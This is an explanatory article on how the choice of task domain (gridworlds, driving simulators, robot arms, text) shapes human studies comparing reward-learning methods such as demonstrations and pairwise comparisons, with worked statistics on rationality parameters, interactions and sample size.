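# Choice of task domain in human studies of reward learning: gridworlds, driving simulators, robot arms and text

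## How studies of reward learning are run

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm infers a reward function, or simply a reward, from human input. The function scores how good a behaviour is, and researchers can use it to train a machine to behave in ways that score highly. They use this approach because reward functions are difficult to write by hand. A designer who lists what a self-driving car should do tends to leave something out, and a car that optimises the incomplete list may behave badly in situations the designer did not foresee. The most influential application so far is fine-tuning large language models on people's judgements of which answer is better.

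People can teach a machine what they want by demonstrating it, picking the better of two attempts, correcting a mistake or writing down the scoring rule. To compare these methods, researchers run user studies in which participants teach a machine by each method, and the researchers measure how well it has learned. The task domain, or testbed, is the environment and task used in the study. It may be a grid on a screen, a driving simulator, a robot arm or a set of texts to judge, and the choice can affect which method works best.

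### Ways of conveying a reward

A specification method is any way for a person to convey what they want. In a demonstration, the participant performs the task, and the algorithm takes the performance as evidence of the reward. In a pairwise comparison, the participant sees two behaviours or two texts and says which is better. In a correction, the participant changes something the machine did, for example by pushing a robot arm off its path. Participants with the necessary skill can also write the reward directly. Other methods are possible, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) adds ratings from 1 to 10 and two kinds of judgement about features of behaviour rather than whole stretches of it.

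*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that one scheme covers these methods. It treats every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options and assumes that the person tends to choose options with high reward. To apply the scheme, a researcher has to state what the options were and what behaviour each one stands for. In a comparison, the options are the two behaviours on the screen. In a demonstration, they are all the trajectories (courses of action from start to finish) that the person could have performed. A person who hits a robot's off switch has chosen a trajectory that stops there over the one that the robot was about to complete. When a designer writes a reward by hand, the options are the rewards that the designer might have written, and each stands for the behaviour that it produces in the training environment. The scheme therefore treats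 the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a definitive statement of it.

Jeon and colleagues point out that researchers do not observe the set of options a demonstrator chose from, and that a wrong assumption about it may make the inferred reward less accurate. For example, a beginner who cannot work the controls of a robot arm is not really choosing among all the movements the arm can make.

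### The Boltzmann choice model

People do not always pick the best option, so the scheme needs a model of their mistakes. Nearly all of the field uses the Boltzmann choice model, in which a person picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. For an option c from a set of many options:

P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / (sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over every option c′ in the set)

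Here r(c) is the reward of the option, and β is the rationality coefficient, which expresses how reliably the person picks better options. For a comparison between A and B the formula shrinks to:

P(A over B) = exp(β × r(A)) / (exp(β × r(A)) + exp(β × r(B)))

Suppose A has reward 1, B has reward 0 and β is 1. Then the person picks A with probability 2.72 / (2.72 + 1), or 73%. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and at β = 5 the person picks A more than 99% of the time.

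The number of options also affects how often a person picks the best one. If the same person, with β still at 1, chooses among ten options, one with reward 1 and nine with reward 0, the chance of picking the best one is 2.72 / (2.72 + 9), or 23%. A demonstration is a choice among far more than ten options, so the same β can describe someone who answers comparisons fairly well but demonstrates poorly.

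To infer rewards from choices, the algorithm uses the formula in reverse. It starts with a range of candidate rewards and gives more weight to those under which the participant's choices were likely. Suppose one candidate puts A ahead of B by one unit and another puts B ahead by the same amount. If the participant picks A, the weight of the first candidate relative to the second rises by a factor of about 2.7 when the researcher has set β to 1, and about 150 when β is 5. An overly high β therefore makes the algorithm treat slips as strong evidence. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in simulations that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it.

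If β is infinite, every choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option must score at least as high as all the others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses this version to prove that comparisons across all possible trajectories narrow down the reward more than demonstrations do, because a demonstration only outranks alternatives that begin from the same starting point. The proof assumes that all the constraints are true, so it doesn't show which method works better with people who make mistakes.

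The β estimated for a person depends on the scale of the rewards. β multiplies the reward, so doubling all rewards has the same effect as doubling β, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) note in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. A β from a driving task and a β from a grid are therefore comparable only if the two rewards are on the same scale. The model also doesn't specify r(c) when the option is a short stretch of behaviour, or segment. Most researchers use the partial return, the sum of the rewards inside the segment. Knox and colleagues dispute that choice, arguing that people also care about the situation in which a segment starts and ends.

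### From task to score

The user study by Ghosal and colleagues had only seven participants, but it included all the usual parts. Participants had to cross a 10×10 grid of coloured tiles and reach the bottom-right corner within 25 steps. Each of the four colours was worth a set number of points, and reaching the corner earned 250. The experimenters told participants the scoring rule but hid it from the learning algorithm, which is called an assigned reward. Participants read instructions, asked questions and practised for as long as they wished.

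Participants gave demonstrations by steering with the arrow keys while the grid advanced six steps a second. If they pressed nothing, the marker kept moving in its last direction. For comparisons, they saw two paths traced on the map, with a count of the steps spent on each colour, and pressed 1 or 2 when they were ready. Each person gave 25 demonstrations and then 25 comparisons, spread evenly over five scoring rules. The researchers used the feedback on four of the rules to estimate the person's β, then used the feedback on the fifth to infer that rule. They worked out the best behaviour under the inferred rule and checked how many points it would earn under the real one.

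The shortfall is the policy regret: the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one. Ghosal and colleagues put it on a scale where 0 means nothing lost and 1 means no better than random behaviour:

regret = 1 − (R_learned − R_random) / (R_true − R_random)

Regret is calculated from points earned under the real rule. If the best possible behaviour earns 300 points, random behaviour earns 100 and behaviour based on the learned reward earns 250, the regret is 1 − (250 − 100)/(300 − 100), or 0.25.

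Regret is the most direct score, but calculating it requires knowing the true reward. Researchers know it in a simulation or when they assign the reward. When participants teach their own preferences, the true reward is unknown, so researchers often hold back some of the participants' comparisons and test whether the learned reward predicts them. They report either the share of correct predictions or a loss that penalises confident errors. Lower loss is better, and on the usual loss a model that gives every answer a 50% chance scores 0.69. This test covers only the pairs that the experimenter chose to show, and a machine that optimises the learned reward may behave in ways that resemble none of them.

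Researchers can also ask participants to judge the result. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) had people watch a robot they had trained and rate, on a seven-point scale, how well it did what they wanted and how easy it had been to train. Separate ratings are useful because a method can produce good behaviour and still be tiresome to use.

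A study can score a learned reward by its numerical values or by the behaviour it produces, and the two scores may disagree because different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. In some simulations, Ghosal and colleagues found that setting β, the assumed level of human rationality, too low increased the error in the reward's values but left the regret about as low as before. The choice of score may therefore change how a study ranks methods.

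Many comparisons of methods involve no people. Metz and colleagues generated all their feedback by computer, in ten environments, and called for human studies to establish how much noise each type of feedback contains. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants rated trajectories and often gave different ratings to those that had earned similar rewards, which a simulated teacher would not do. The rewards learned from their ratings still worked almost as well as those learned from simulated ratings.

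### Four kinds of testbed

Gridworlds are the simplest of the four domains. In the delivery game that Knox and colleagues built, the participant sees a yellow van on a 10×10 map with roads, houses, coins, roadblocks and sheep. The instructions explain that arriving at the destination earns $50, hitting a sheep costs $50, and each move costs $1 or $2 depending on the road surface. The participant first drives the van around practice maps, then compares pairs of short routes shown side by side and answers which is better, "same" or "can't tell". A computer can work out the best move from every cell of such a map, which makes regret easy to calculate.

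In driving simulator studies, participants usually watch simulated drives. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), a typical example, they see two drives that start from the same position, with another car on the road, and say which they prefer. In one version they also say which feature, such as speed or distance to the other car, mattered most. There is no score, because the purpose is to learn the driving style that participants would like. *Active preference-based learning of reward functions*, by Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, uses comparisons for driving partly because people have trouble demonstrating an aggressive manoeuvre.

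Bıyık and colleagues used a Fetch robot, whose arm has seven joints. Participants try to get the end of the arm as close as possible to a goal while keeping it low and clear of a box. They give demonstrations by steering the end of the arm from a keyboard, and comparisons by watching the robot carry out two movements and choosing one. A demonstration here depends on the participant's skill with the controls as well as their idea of a good movement. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) lists the difficulty of remote control and the number of joints among the reasons human demonstrations often fall short of the best behaviour.

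Text tasks require almost no controls. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers read a post from the discussion site Reddit and two summaries of it, then said which summary was better. Their instructions explained what Reddit is, translated its slang and included a worked example. In a separate exercise, they rated summaries on seven-point scales, including one for how well the summary represented the post. To give a demonstration, a labeler would have to write a summary.

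Some studies use tasks outside these four domains. Bıyık's dissertation, for example, also covers leg exoskeletons. But most of the evidence on how the choice of task affects comparisons between methods comes from the four.

### What changes along with the task

Grid and robot-arm studies differ in their task, and they also tend to differ in their interface, meaning what participants see and how they respond. Researchers can also change the interface without changing the task. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) showed people two robot trajectories and replaced the either-or choice with a slider, so that people could also show how strong their preference was. Ghosal and colleagues deliberately made demonstrations hard in their coloured-grid study by using a clock and a sliding marker. With a pause between moves, participants might have given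 nearly perfect demonstrations on the same grid.

Researchers must also choose which pairs participants compare. Bıyık and colleagues remark that asking whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour is pointless because nobody can tell the difference. They compared two rules for selecting pairs, one based on how many candidate rewards the answer would eliminate and another that also accounts for how uncertain the person is likely to be. Participants found the second rule's questions easier on a driving simulator, a simulated robot that tosses an object into baskets, and the Fetch arm.

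A pilot study in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* suggests that changing the questions can make people appear much more reliable on the same task. The estimate of β was about 1.6 when participants only compared simulated drives, and 5.65 when they also said which feature mattered. Under the Boltzmann model, these values correspond to 83% and more than 99% correct answers for two drives one unit of reward apart. The pilot had only a few users, and the second condition also selected pairs that differed in fewer respects, so the extra question may not explain the increase.

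Participants also differ between studies. Knox and colleagues recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Six of the 15 people who trained the Fetch arm with both demonstrations and comparisons had experience in robotics. The labelers who judged summaries improved through practice and feedback. If comparisons work better on the arm and demonstrations work better on a grid, the reason could be the keyboard, the choice of pairs or the participants. To attribute the difference to the task, a researcher has to run the same methods on more than one task and keep everything else as similar as the tasks allow.

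## When the task decides which method wins

Suppose two research groups compare demonstrations with pairwise comparisons, each on its own task, and score the learned rewards from 0 to 100. Here are some invented scores:

| | Task A | Task B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 80 | 50 | 65 |
| Comparisons | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Gap (demonstrations minus comparisons) | +15 | −15 | 0 |

The group with task A will correctly report that demonstrations work better on its task, and the group with task B will correctly report that comparisons work better on its own. A third group that runs both tasks and publishes only the averages will report a tie, although the methods are 15 points apart on each task. In real studies, the better method may also change with the task when one task is much harder to demonstrate than the other.

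A method-by-task interaction occurs when the gap between methods changes in size or direction from one task to another. Its size is the gap on one task minus the gap on the other, which here is 15 − (−15), or 30 points. The main effect of the method is the gap averaged over the tasks, which here is zero.

A task can be harder without producing an interaction. If demonstrations score 60 and comparisons 45 on a task C, both methods score 20 points lower than on task A, but the gap is still 15. A researcher could use either task and reach the same conclusion. Task B does produce an interaction, because demonstrations score 30 points lower than on task A while comparisons score the same.

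### Gaps that shrink and gaps that reverse

Now suppose demonstrations score 70 on task D and comparisons score 65. Demonstrations still lead, but by 5 points rather than the 15 on task A, so method and task interact across A and D. Someone choosing a method for a new task could reasonably choose demonstrations if every known task were like A, C or D. With task B included, they need to know which of the four the new task resembles.

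Shrinking gaps are also harder to interpret than reversals, because they can depend on the scale. If demonstrations beat comparisons by 80 to 40 on one task and by 40 to 20 on another, the difference halves but the ratio stays the same, so whether the advantage has shrunk depends on which measure the researcher uses. A gap can also shrink because both methods score close to the maximum (a ceiling effect). When the gap reverses, both measures show a different method ahead on each task.

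### Tasks as a sample

A researcher who has tested two methods on one task usually wants to say something about the methods in general. The argument against doing so runs as follows:

1. The general claim is about many tasks, including ones that nobody has tested.
2. The advantage of one method over another can vary between tasks.
3. The experimenter used one task out of the many they could have used.
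4. A single task gives no information about how much the advantage varies from task to task.
5. The experimenter therefore cannot say how close the result is to the average over tasks, or how likely another task is to reverse it.

Researchers already reason this way about participants. They would not accept a thousand comparisons from one person as evidence about people in general, however precisely the study measured that person.

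The point can be put in a formula. Let τ be the standard deviation of the method's true advantage from task to task, T the number of tasks, and e the error that comes from testing a limited number of people. If the tasks are a random sample, the standard error of the estimated average advantage is:

√(τ²/T + e²)

With one task, τ at 15 points and e at 3, the standard error is 15.3 points. Recruiting thousands more participants would bring e close to zero, but the standard error would still be 15. Using nine tasks, with e still at 3, would reduce the standard error to 5.8.

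Psychologists have argued about this for decades, starting with experiments on words. An experiment published in 1970 found that people recognise words with several meanings faster than words with one. Herbert Clark reanalysed the data in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973), treating both the people and the words as samples, and the effect disappeared. The fallacy is to draw conclusions about words in general from an analysis that treats the words in the experiment as the only ones of interest.

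*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* illustrates the fallacy with two possible titles for a brain-imaging paper. One describes a brain region as responding more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", and the other describes it as responding more to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would choose the second, although it is a much broader claim. A reward-learning paper overgeneralizes in the same way if it concludes that comparisons outperform demonstrations after a test on one 10×10 grid.

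Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, found that social psychologists seldom account for the sampling of stimuli, such as the photographs of faces they show participants. Yarkoni (2020), in *The generalizability crisis*, extended the complaint to much of psychology. He argued that a verbal hypothesis and its statistical test must refer to roughly the same set of possible observations. By that standard, a test that accounts only for differences between participants cannot support a claim about tasks in general.

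### Whether one task can be enough

*Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021), a reply to Yarkoni, argues that generality comes from theories that explain what settings have in common, not from testing in more settings. By the same argument, a reward-learning researcher who understands why a method wins needs only one task to show it. If demonstrations fail on a robot arm because beginners cannot work the controls, engineers can predict that demonstrations will fail wherever the controls are that hard and succeed where they are easy.

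This is a good objection to testing tasks at random, but it doesn't justify most one-task studies. A robot arm differs from a grid in much more than its controls. To show that the controls are responsible for a result, the researcher has to change only the controls, which amounts to adding a second task. *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999) similarly argues that with too few stimuli, researchers may be wrong about what caused an effect as well as how widely it holds.

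*There is no generalizability crisis*, another reply to Yarkoni, objects that nobody can define the full set of ways to test a psychological concept. Similarly, no one has a list of reward-learning tasks from which to draw a random sample, so the formula above is an idealisation and τ is at best a rough estimate. Generalising from one task is no safer without such a list, and the lack of one is a reason to make narrower claims, for example about navigation tasks in which people steer with arrow keys.

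Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, takes a position between the two camps. He thinks researchers should vary their stimuli mainly to check that an effect has the cause they think it has, and that five to ten well-chosen stimuli can be more than enough in many situations. He also wants them to report the result for each stimulus, not just the average. In one of his examples, 105 undergraduates chose partners for a task from photographs. On average, an expansive pose made almost no difference to how often they chose Black partners (23% against 22%), and the original paper concluded that pose did not matter for them. But pose had a statistically significant effect for about half of the photographs. Participants chose one man 47% of the time when his pose was constricted and 13% when it was expansive. Effects in opposite directions had cancelled out in the average, as they do in the invented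 table.

### How many participants an interaction takes

Testing for an interaction takes many more participants than testing which method is better on average. Gelman (2018) calculated how many in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. Take a study with N participants, two methods and two tasks, in which each person uses one method on one task. Let σ be the standard deviation of scores among people in the same condition.

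The main effect is the average of one half of the participants minus the average of the other half. Each average has variance σ²/(N/2), and the variances add up, so:

standard error of the main effect = √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction is a difference between two differences. It uses four averages, each from a quarter of the participants:

standard error of the interaction = √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

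The interaction therefore has twice the standard error of the main effect. Because the standard error falls with the square root of the number of people, a study needs four times as many people to estimate an interaction with the same relative precision as a main effect of the same size. If the interaction is half as large as the main effect, the study needs sixteen times as many.

Suppose demonstrations beat comparisons by an average of 10 points across two tasks, and σ is 20. Detecting this main effect with 80% probability takes about 128 participants. If the gap is 15 points on one task and 5 on the other, the interaction is also 10 points, but detecting it with the same probability takes about 512 participants. If the gaps are 12.5 and 7.5, the interaction is 5 points, and detecting it takes about 2,048. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* shows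 the same fourfold increase each time the interaction halves, with 664 participants needed for an interaction of 0.6 standard deviations, 2,656 for 0.3 and 10,624 for 0.15.

With only 128 people, a study has about a 10% chance of detecting the 5-point interaction. Only a large overestimate of the interaction can reach statistical significance in a study that small. In Gelman's simulation, the significant estimates averaged more than three times the true value.

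The factor of sixteen depends on the assumption that the interaction is half the size of the main effect. In a 2023 post on the same subject, Gelman calls this a reasonable starting point for psychology and medicine, and notes that an interaction twice the size of the main effect needs no extra people. Researchers who compare specification methods can aim for a large interaction by picking two tasks on which they expect very different results.

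Detecting a reversal takes fewer participants than detecting a shrinking gap. According to an earlier post on Data Colada, the blog where Simonsohn writes, showing that a change of conditions removes an effect takes at least twice as many people per condition as showing the effect itself. The second study also has four conditions instead of two, so if the first needed 100 participants, the second needs at least 400. If the change removes only 70% of the effect, it needs 800. Some reversals need only 30% to 50% more people per condition than the original study, and a complete reversal like the one in the invented table needs fewer still. Detecting the 30-point interaction between A and B would take the same total number of people as detecting a 15-point gap on task A alone.

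Many studies of reward learning have everyone use both methods, as Ghosal and colleagues did with their seven participants. This design needs fewer people because differences in general ability cancel out when each person is compared with themselves. It reduces the standard errors of both the main effect and the interaction, but the interaction's is still twice as large if everyone also does both tasks and the remaining errors are independent. A study with a few dozen people can detect a large reversal, but not a modest change in the gap between methods.

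### The same comparison on a grid and a robot arm

In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) compared two ways of writing a reward by hand. They are among the few to have run the same comparison in two domains. In joint design, the usual approach, a person considers several training environments at once and tries to find a single reward that produces good behaviour in all of them. A change that fixes behaviour in one environment often spoils it in another. In independent design, the person writes a separate reward for each environment, and an algorithm combines them by treating each one as evidence about the true reward, as in the scheme of Jeon and colleagues.

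The first study used a gridworld with five kinds of terrain. Thirty people from Mechanical Turk saw five maps and the path that a hidden reward would produce on each. They adjusted sliders that set how much each terrain counted until the machine followed those paths. Everyone used both methods, always starting with independent design. The researchers then calculated regret on 100 new maps.

The second study used a simulated seven-joint Jaco arm in a room with a table, a vase and a person. The sliders set the importance of the robot hand's distance from the person's head, the person's torso, the vase and the table. Sixty people took part, and this time the researchers varied which method came first.

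Independent design did better on every measure in both studies. Averaged over the two domains, it took 51.4% less time, produced 69.8% less regret and scored 84.6% higher for ease of use. On the grid, its average ease-of-use rating was 5.49, compared with 2.35 for joint design. To check whether the gain came only from the algorithm that interprets the rewards, the researchers applied the same inference to the jointly designed rewards. Independent design still had significantly lower regret in both domains.

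The arm study is better evidence than a second grid study would have been. The advantage cannot depend on square cells or on counting terrain, because the arm has neither. But both studies used sliders, a handful of features, online participants and a target path that the experimenters supplied. Ratner and colleagues acknowledge that real designers would have to come up with the desired behaviour themselves. Agreement between the two domains does not show much about what would happen if any of these shared conditions changed.

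Ratner and colleagues analysed the grid and arm studies separately and reported no test of the interaction between method and domain, so their results don't show that the advantage was equally large in both. Two significant results may differ in size, and a significant result may not differ reliably from a non-significant one. Data Colada lists the mistake of assuming that it does among the reasons so many published interactions appear to have worked.

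The researchers did find interactions within the gridworld. In one follow-up, they varied how many of the five terrains appeared on each map. Independent design tended to do better with three or four terrains per map, but the methods performed about equally with two or with all five. The trade-offs between two terrains are easy under either method, and when all five appear, a person designing for one map has to set every slider anyway, so dividing up the problem saves little effort.

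Another follow-up varied how many rewards would produce the target path on a map. Independent design gave significantly lower regret when there were many, which made each map easy to solve, but the improvement was smaller and not significant when there were few. A further experiment varied the number of maps, and independent design was significantly faster with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

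In these experiments the advantage shrank or vanished, but independent design was never clearly worse. They also suggest that the labels "gridworld" and "robot arm" poorly describe the task features that matter, since changing the number of terrains per map could remove an advantage that had held up when the researchers moved from a grid to an arm. A researcher with a theory of why a method works can use it to choose which task features to vary, and some may be easier to vary within one domain than between two.

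### What preregistration can and cannot fix

In the main grid study, Ratner and colleagues chose maps on which some of the terrains were missing, because a self-driving car rarely meets every kind of weather, traffic and road in one place. But the follow-up showed that such maps also favour independent design, so the main study's result depended partly on that choice.

Preregistration, in which researchers record their plan before collecting data, would not have revealed it. Its purpose is to limit the choices researchers can make after seeing the results. *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* lists several such choices, including which participants to exclude, which other variables to adjust for, how to combine the measures and when to stop collecting data. In a study of reward learning, the plan can also fix whether the main score is regret or participants' ratings, what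 value of β the algorithm assumes, and how to treat data from participants who misunderstood the instructions.

These commitments protect only the tests named in the plan. Gelman warns against preregistering a main effect and then looking through the interactions for something interesting, since they are much noisier. A researcher who expects the task to matter should register the predicted interaction, including its direction, and recruit enough people to test it.

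Researchers choose a task before they register a study plan. A team that has developed a new way of learning from comparisons might try it informally on three tasks, pick the one that people find hardest to demonstrate, register the study and follow the plan exactly. Their statistics would be sound for that task, but their conclusion about comparisons in general could still be wrong. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because people invent methods to solve particular problems and naturally test them on those problems. Aggressive driving is hard to demonstrate, which gave Sadigh and colleagues a sensible reason to use comparisons but is also a reason to expect demonstrations to do badly there.

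A plan could help more if it listed the tasks the team had already tried and explained why they kept the one they used. The team could also include a task on which they expect their method to lose, or ask supporters of the rival method to choose a task.

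## Ease of demonstrating: when demonstrations beat comparisons

In the invented table, demonstrations scored 30 points lower on task B than on task A, while comparisons scored the same on both. Real tasks can differ like this when one is harder to perform but no harder to judge. Ease of demonstrating is how close people come to the best behaviour when they perform a task themselves, with the controls and time the experimenter gives them. Ease of judging is how reliably they pick the better of two behaviours they are shown.

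A task can be easy to judge but hard to perform because performing it takes skills that judging does not. A demonstrator has to plan ahead, predict how the vehicle or robot will respond and work the controls in time, whereas a judge only has to look at the results. Ghosal and colleagues point out that people with mistaken beliefs about how an environment responds will plan badly in it, but those beliefs make no difference when they compare two finished trajectories. Other failings, such as undervaluing rewards that arrive late, affect both performing and judging. Some tasks are also easier to perform than to judge. Most people can walk home by their favourite route but would struggle to recognise it in a list of map coordinates.

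### How much an algorithm learns from one answer

A demonstration is a choice among many behaviours, so a good one rules out many alternatives. If the person performs badly, their behaviour may be poor under every reward, and the algorithm learns almost nothing. A comparison offers only two options, so the algorithm can learn less from a correct answer, but the person has fewer ways to go wrong.

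Suppose an algorithm knows that a person has one of four rewards, all equally likely, and that there are 24 possible behaviours. Each reward gives 1 to its own best behaviour and 0 to the other 23. Four of the behaviours are therefore each best under one reward, and the other 20 earn 0 under all four. One bit of information settles a question with two equally likely answers, so identifying one reward out of four takes 2 bits.

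In the Boltzmann model with β = 1, a demonstrator's best behaviour has weight e¹, or 2.72, and each of the other 23 has weight 1, for a total of 25.72. The person picks a worthless behaviour with probability 20/25.72, or 78%, which gives the algorithm no information about the reward. The other 22% of the time, the person picks one of the four good behaviours, and the probability of the matching reward rises from 25% to 2.72/5.72, or 48%, while the other three fall to 17% each. This reduces the uncertainty from 2 bits to 1.83, a gain of 0.17 bits. On average, a demonstration therefore yields 0.22 × 0.17, or about 0.04 bits.

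At β = 5, the best behaviour has weight 148.4. The person now picks a good behaviour 88% of the time. When they do, the probability of the matching reward rises to 98%, a gain of 1.83 bits. The average gain is 0.88 × 1.83, or about 1.6 bits.

Now let the person compare two of the four good behaviours. The information in the answer is:

information = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer once the reward is known

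Before the person answers, both answers are equally likely, so the first term is 1 bit. Half the time, the true reward favours one of the two behaviours. At β = 1, the person then picks that behaviour with probability 73%, which leaves 0.84 bits of uncertainty. The other half of the time, the reward favours neither and the person picks at random, which leaves 1 bit. The answer therefore yields 1 − (0.84 + 1)/2, or 0.08 bits, twice as much as the demonstration. At β = 5, the 0.84 falls to 0.06 and the answer yields 0.47 bits, less than a third of what the demonstration yields.

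| Bits per answer | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 | No mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 0.04 | 0.23 | 1.61 | 2.00 |
| Comparison of two good behaviours | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Comparison of two behaviours picked at random | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The two methods are equally informative near β = 2, but that number is specific to this example. With no worthless behaviours, a demonstration at β = 1 would yield 0.17 bits, more than the comparison would. At β = 1, the comparison is more informative only when there are seven or more worthless behaviours. Adding ways to fail at a task can therefore change which method is more informative, even if participants' β stays the same.

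The last row of the table shows that the informativeness of comparisons also depends on who picks the pairs. Most random pairs consist of two worthless behaviours, and the person's answer to such a pair provides no information. If the experimenter shows random pairs, demonstrations are more informative than comparisons at every β in the table.

People are unlikely to have the same β for both methods. If they demonstrate at β = 1 and compare at β = 5, a well-chosen comparison yields about twelve times as much information as a demonstration, but with the values swapped, a demonstration yields about twenty times as much as a comparison. The table also gives bits per answer rather than per minute, which favours demonstrations when they take longer to give than comparisons.

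### The reversal in simulation

Ghosal and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in simulations on their coloured grid. Their simulated person gave demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops (halting the machine partway along a trajectory), all with the same β. For each type, they worked out how much an algorithm could expect to learn from the most informative question it could ask. Comparisons were more informative than demonstrations at low β but less informative at high β.

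The result surprised the researchers, because a demonstration is a choice among all possible trajectories and might be expected always to carry the most information. To explain it, they built a small artificial environment in which a simulated person wants either more or less of one of several aspects of behaviour. Each aspect has two extreme options, one very good and one very bad for that person, and many more cautious options with milder rewards. An extreme choice is strong evidence of what the person wants, but a noisy demonstrator often picks a cautious option because there are so many of them. A comparison between the two extremes leaves out the cautious options.

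In this environment, a comparison can test an aspect the person doesn't care about, because the algorithm has to learn which one matters. The person then has no preference between the two options. This happens more often when there are more aspects. Comparisons were more informative than demonstrations at every β when there was only one aspect, but with several, the better method could depend on β. In the case that Ghosal and colleagues plotted, it changed near β = 1. A low β therefore favours comparisons less when there are many aspects the person might care about.

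These results count against the common practice of starting with demonstrations and then refining the reward with comparisons. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained a machine to play video games this way in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, and several robotics researchers adopted the same order. Ghosal and colleagues argue that no fixed order is right for everyone, since a person who demonstrates badly may give the algorithm more information by answering comparisons from the start.

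### Measuring how well people perform

To choose between methods in this way, an algorithm needs an estimate of β for each. Many researchers set β to 1 or another fixed value for all types of feedback. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) instead gives demonstrations their own β.

Ghosal and colleagues calibrate β by finding the value that makes a person's feedback on known rewards most likely. In simulations with four known rewards and five pieces of feedback on each, the estimates were off by about 0.05 on average for all three types of feedback. The method assumes that people make the same sort of mistakes when pursuing a goal they are given as when pursuing their own.

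Calibration also assumes that a person's β is similar from one reward to another. The researchers tested this by simulating people with systematic biases. When the simulated people were shortsighted, the estimated β hardly changed with the reward, and using it reduced regret. When they were too optimistic about what would happen, the estimate varied more, and the calibrated algorithm did no better than one that assumed β = 1. When they were both shortsighted and too attentive to the most intense moments of an experience, calibration reduced regret from 0.37 to 0.11. An algorithm with an exact model of both biases reached 0.05.

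Overestimating β does harm because the algorithm treats slips as strong evidence. The researchers explained that underestimating it does less harm because, if a person never slips, no other reward fits their choices better than the true one, however low the assumed β. A low value therefore only makes the algorithm less confident than it could be. At β = 0 the algorithm would ignore the feedback altogether, so the advice to err on the low side has a limit.

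A wrong β also causes problems when the algorithm uses it to select the type of feedback. In one simulation, the person's β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for emergency stops and 10 for comparisons. An algorithm that assumed 1 for all three tended to select the wrong type, and correcting β for this selection improved results greatly. In another simulation, the algorithm assumed 10 for every type of feedback when the true values were between 0.1 and 1. In that case, using the right β to interpret the feedback mattered more than using it to select the type.

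### A grid with slippery controls

In the user study by Ghosal and colleagues, participants giving demonstrations had just over four seconds to steer a sliding marker across a coloured grid. Comparisons had no time limit, and participants could calculate which path was better from the step counts and the points for each colour.

The participants answered comparisons almost perfectly. Calibrating β did not detectably change what the algorithm learned from their comparisons (p = 0.34), but it reduced regret when the algorithm learned from their demonstrations (p = 0.02). The improvement was especially large when the algorithm could choose between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001). The averages came from 35 trials, five for each of seven people, so the evidence about how people differ is limited.

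This experiment tested whether an algorithm should calibrate β, and the researchers report no test of demonstrations against comparisons. The result of such a test would have depended on difficulties they had built into the interface. A pause between moves would have made demonstrations easier, and hiding the step counts would have made comparisons harder, with no change to the grid or the scoring rules. The same gridworld can therefore be easier or harder to demonstrate in, depending on the interface.

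The same grid would be a good way to test whether ease of demonstrating determines which method works better. An experimenter could have people give both kinds of feedback, once with the clock running and once with the grid waiting for each key press. This would affect only the demonstrations, so any change in the gap between the methods would be due to the controls. Ghosal and colleagues ran only the version with the clock, so their study does not show how much of the difficulty of demonstrating came from the clock.

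### Questions that people can answer

Researchers can also make comparisons easier or harder to judge by changing the rule an algorithm uses to pick the pairs. Some rules produce questions that people can hardly answer. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Asking Easy Questions* that this happens with volume removal, a popular rule that is meant to eliminate as many candidate rewards as possible. In practice, it favours pairs for which the algorithm assigns equal probability to both answers.

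Both answers may be equally likely for two different reasons. The candidate rewards may be split, with half clearly favouring each behaviour, in which case the person will find the question easy and the answer will be useful. Or the two behaviours may be so alike that anyone would have to guess. Volume removal gives both kinds of pair the same score, and Bıyık and colleagues proved that two identical trajectories get the highest score possible. The method works in practice only because the computer's search tends to settle on other pairs before it finds identical ones.

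They instead maximise the information in the answer, using the same formula as in the worked example. For two identical trajectories, the uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit, and it is still 1 bit once the reward is known, so the information is zero. When half the candidate rewards strongly favour one trajectory and half the other, the uncertainty starts at 1 bit but falls close to zero once the reward is known, so the information is close to 1 bit. The rule therefore avoids hard questions without a separate measure of difficulty, though it relies on the choice model being right about which questions people find hard.

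Bıyık and colleagues first tested the information and volume removal rules on simulated people in four settings: an abstract control problem, a driving simulator, a robot that tosses objects into baskets and a simulated Fetch arm. Depending on the task, simulated people gave an average of 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers under the information rule and 5.1 to 6.0 under volume removal. When they could also answer "about equal", they gave 1.1 to 1.7 wrong answers under the information rule and 2.0 to 2.8 under volume removal. The algorithm learned faster with the information rule in all four settings, though the size of the advantage varied by task.

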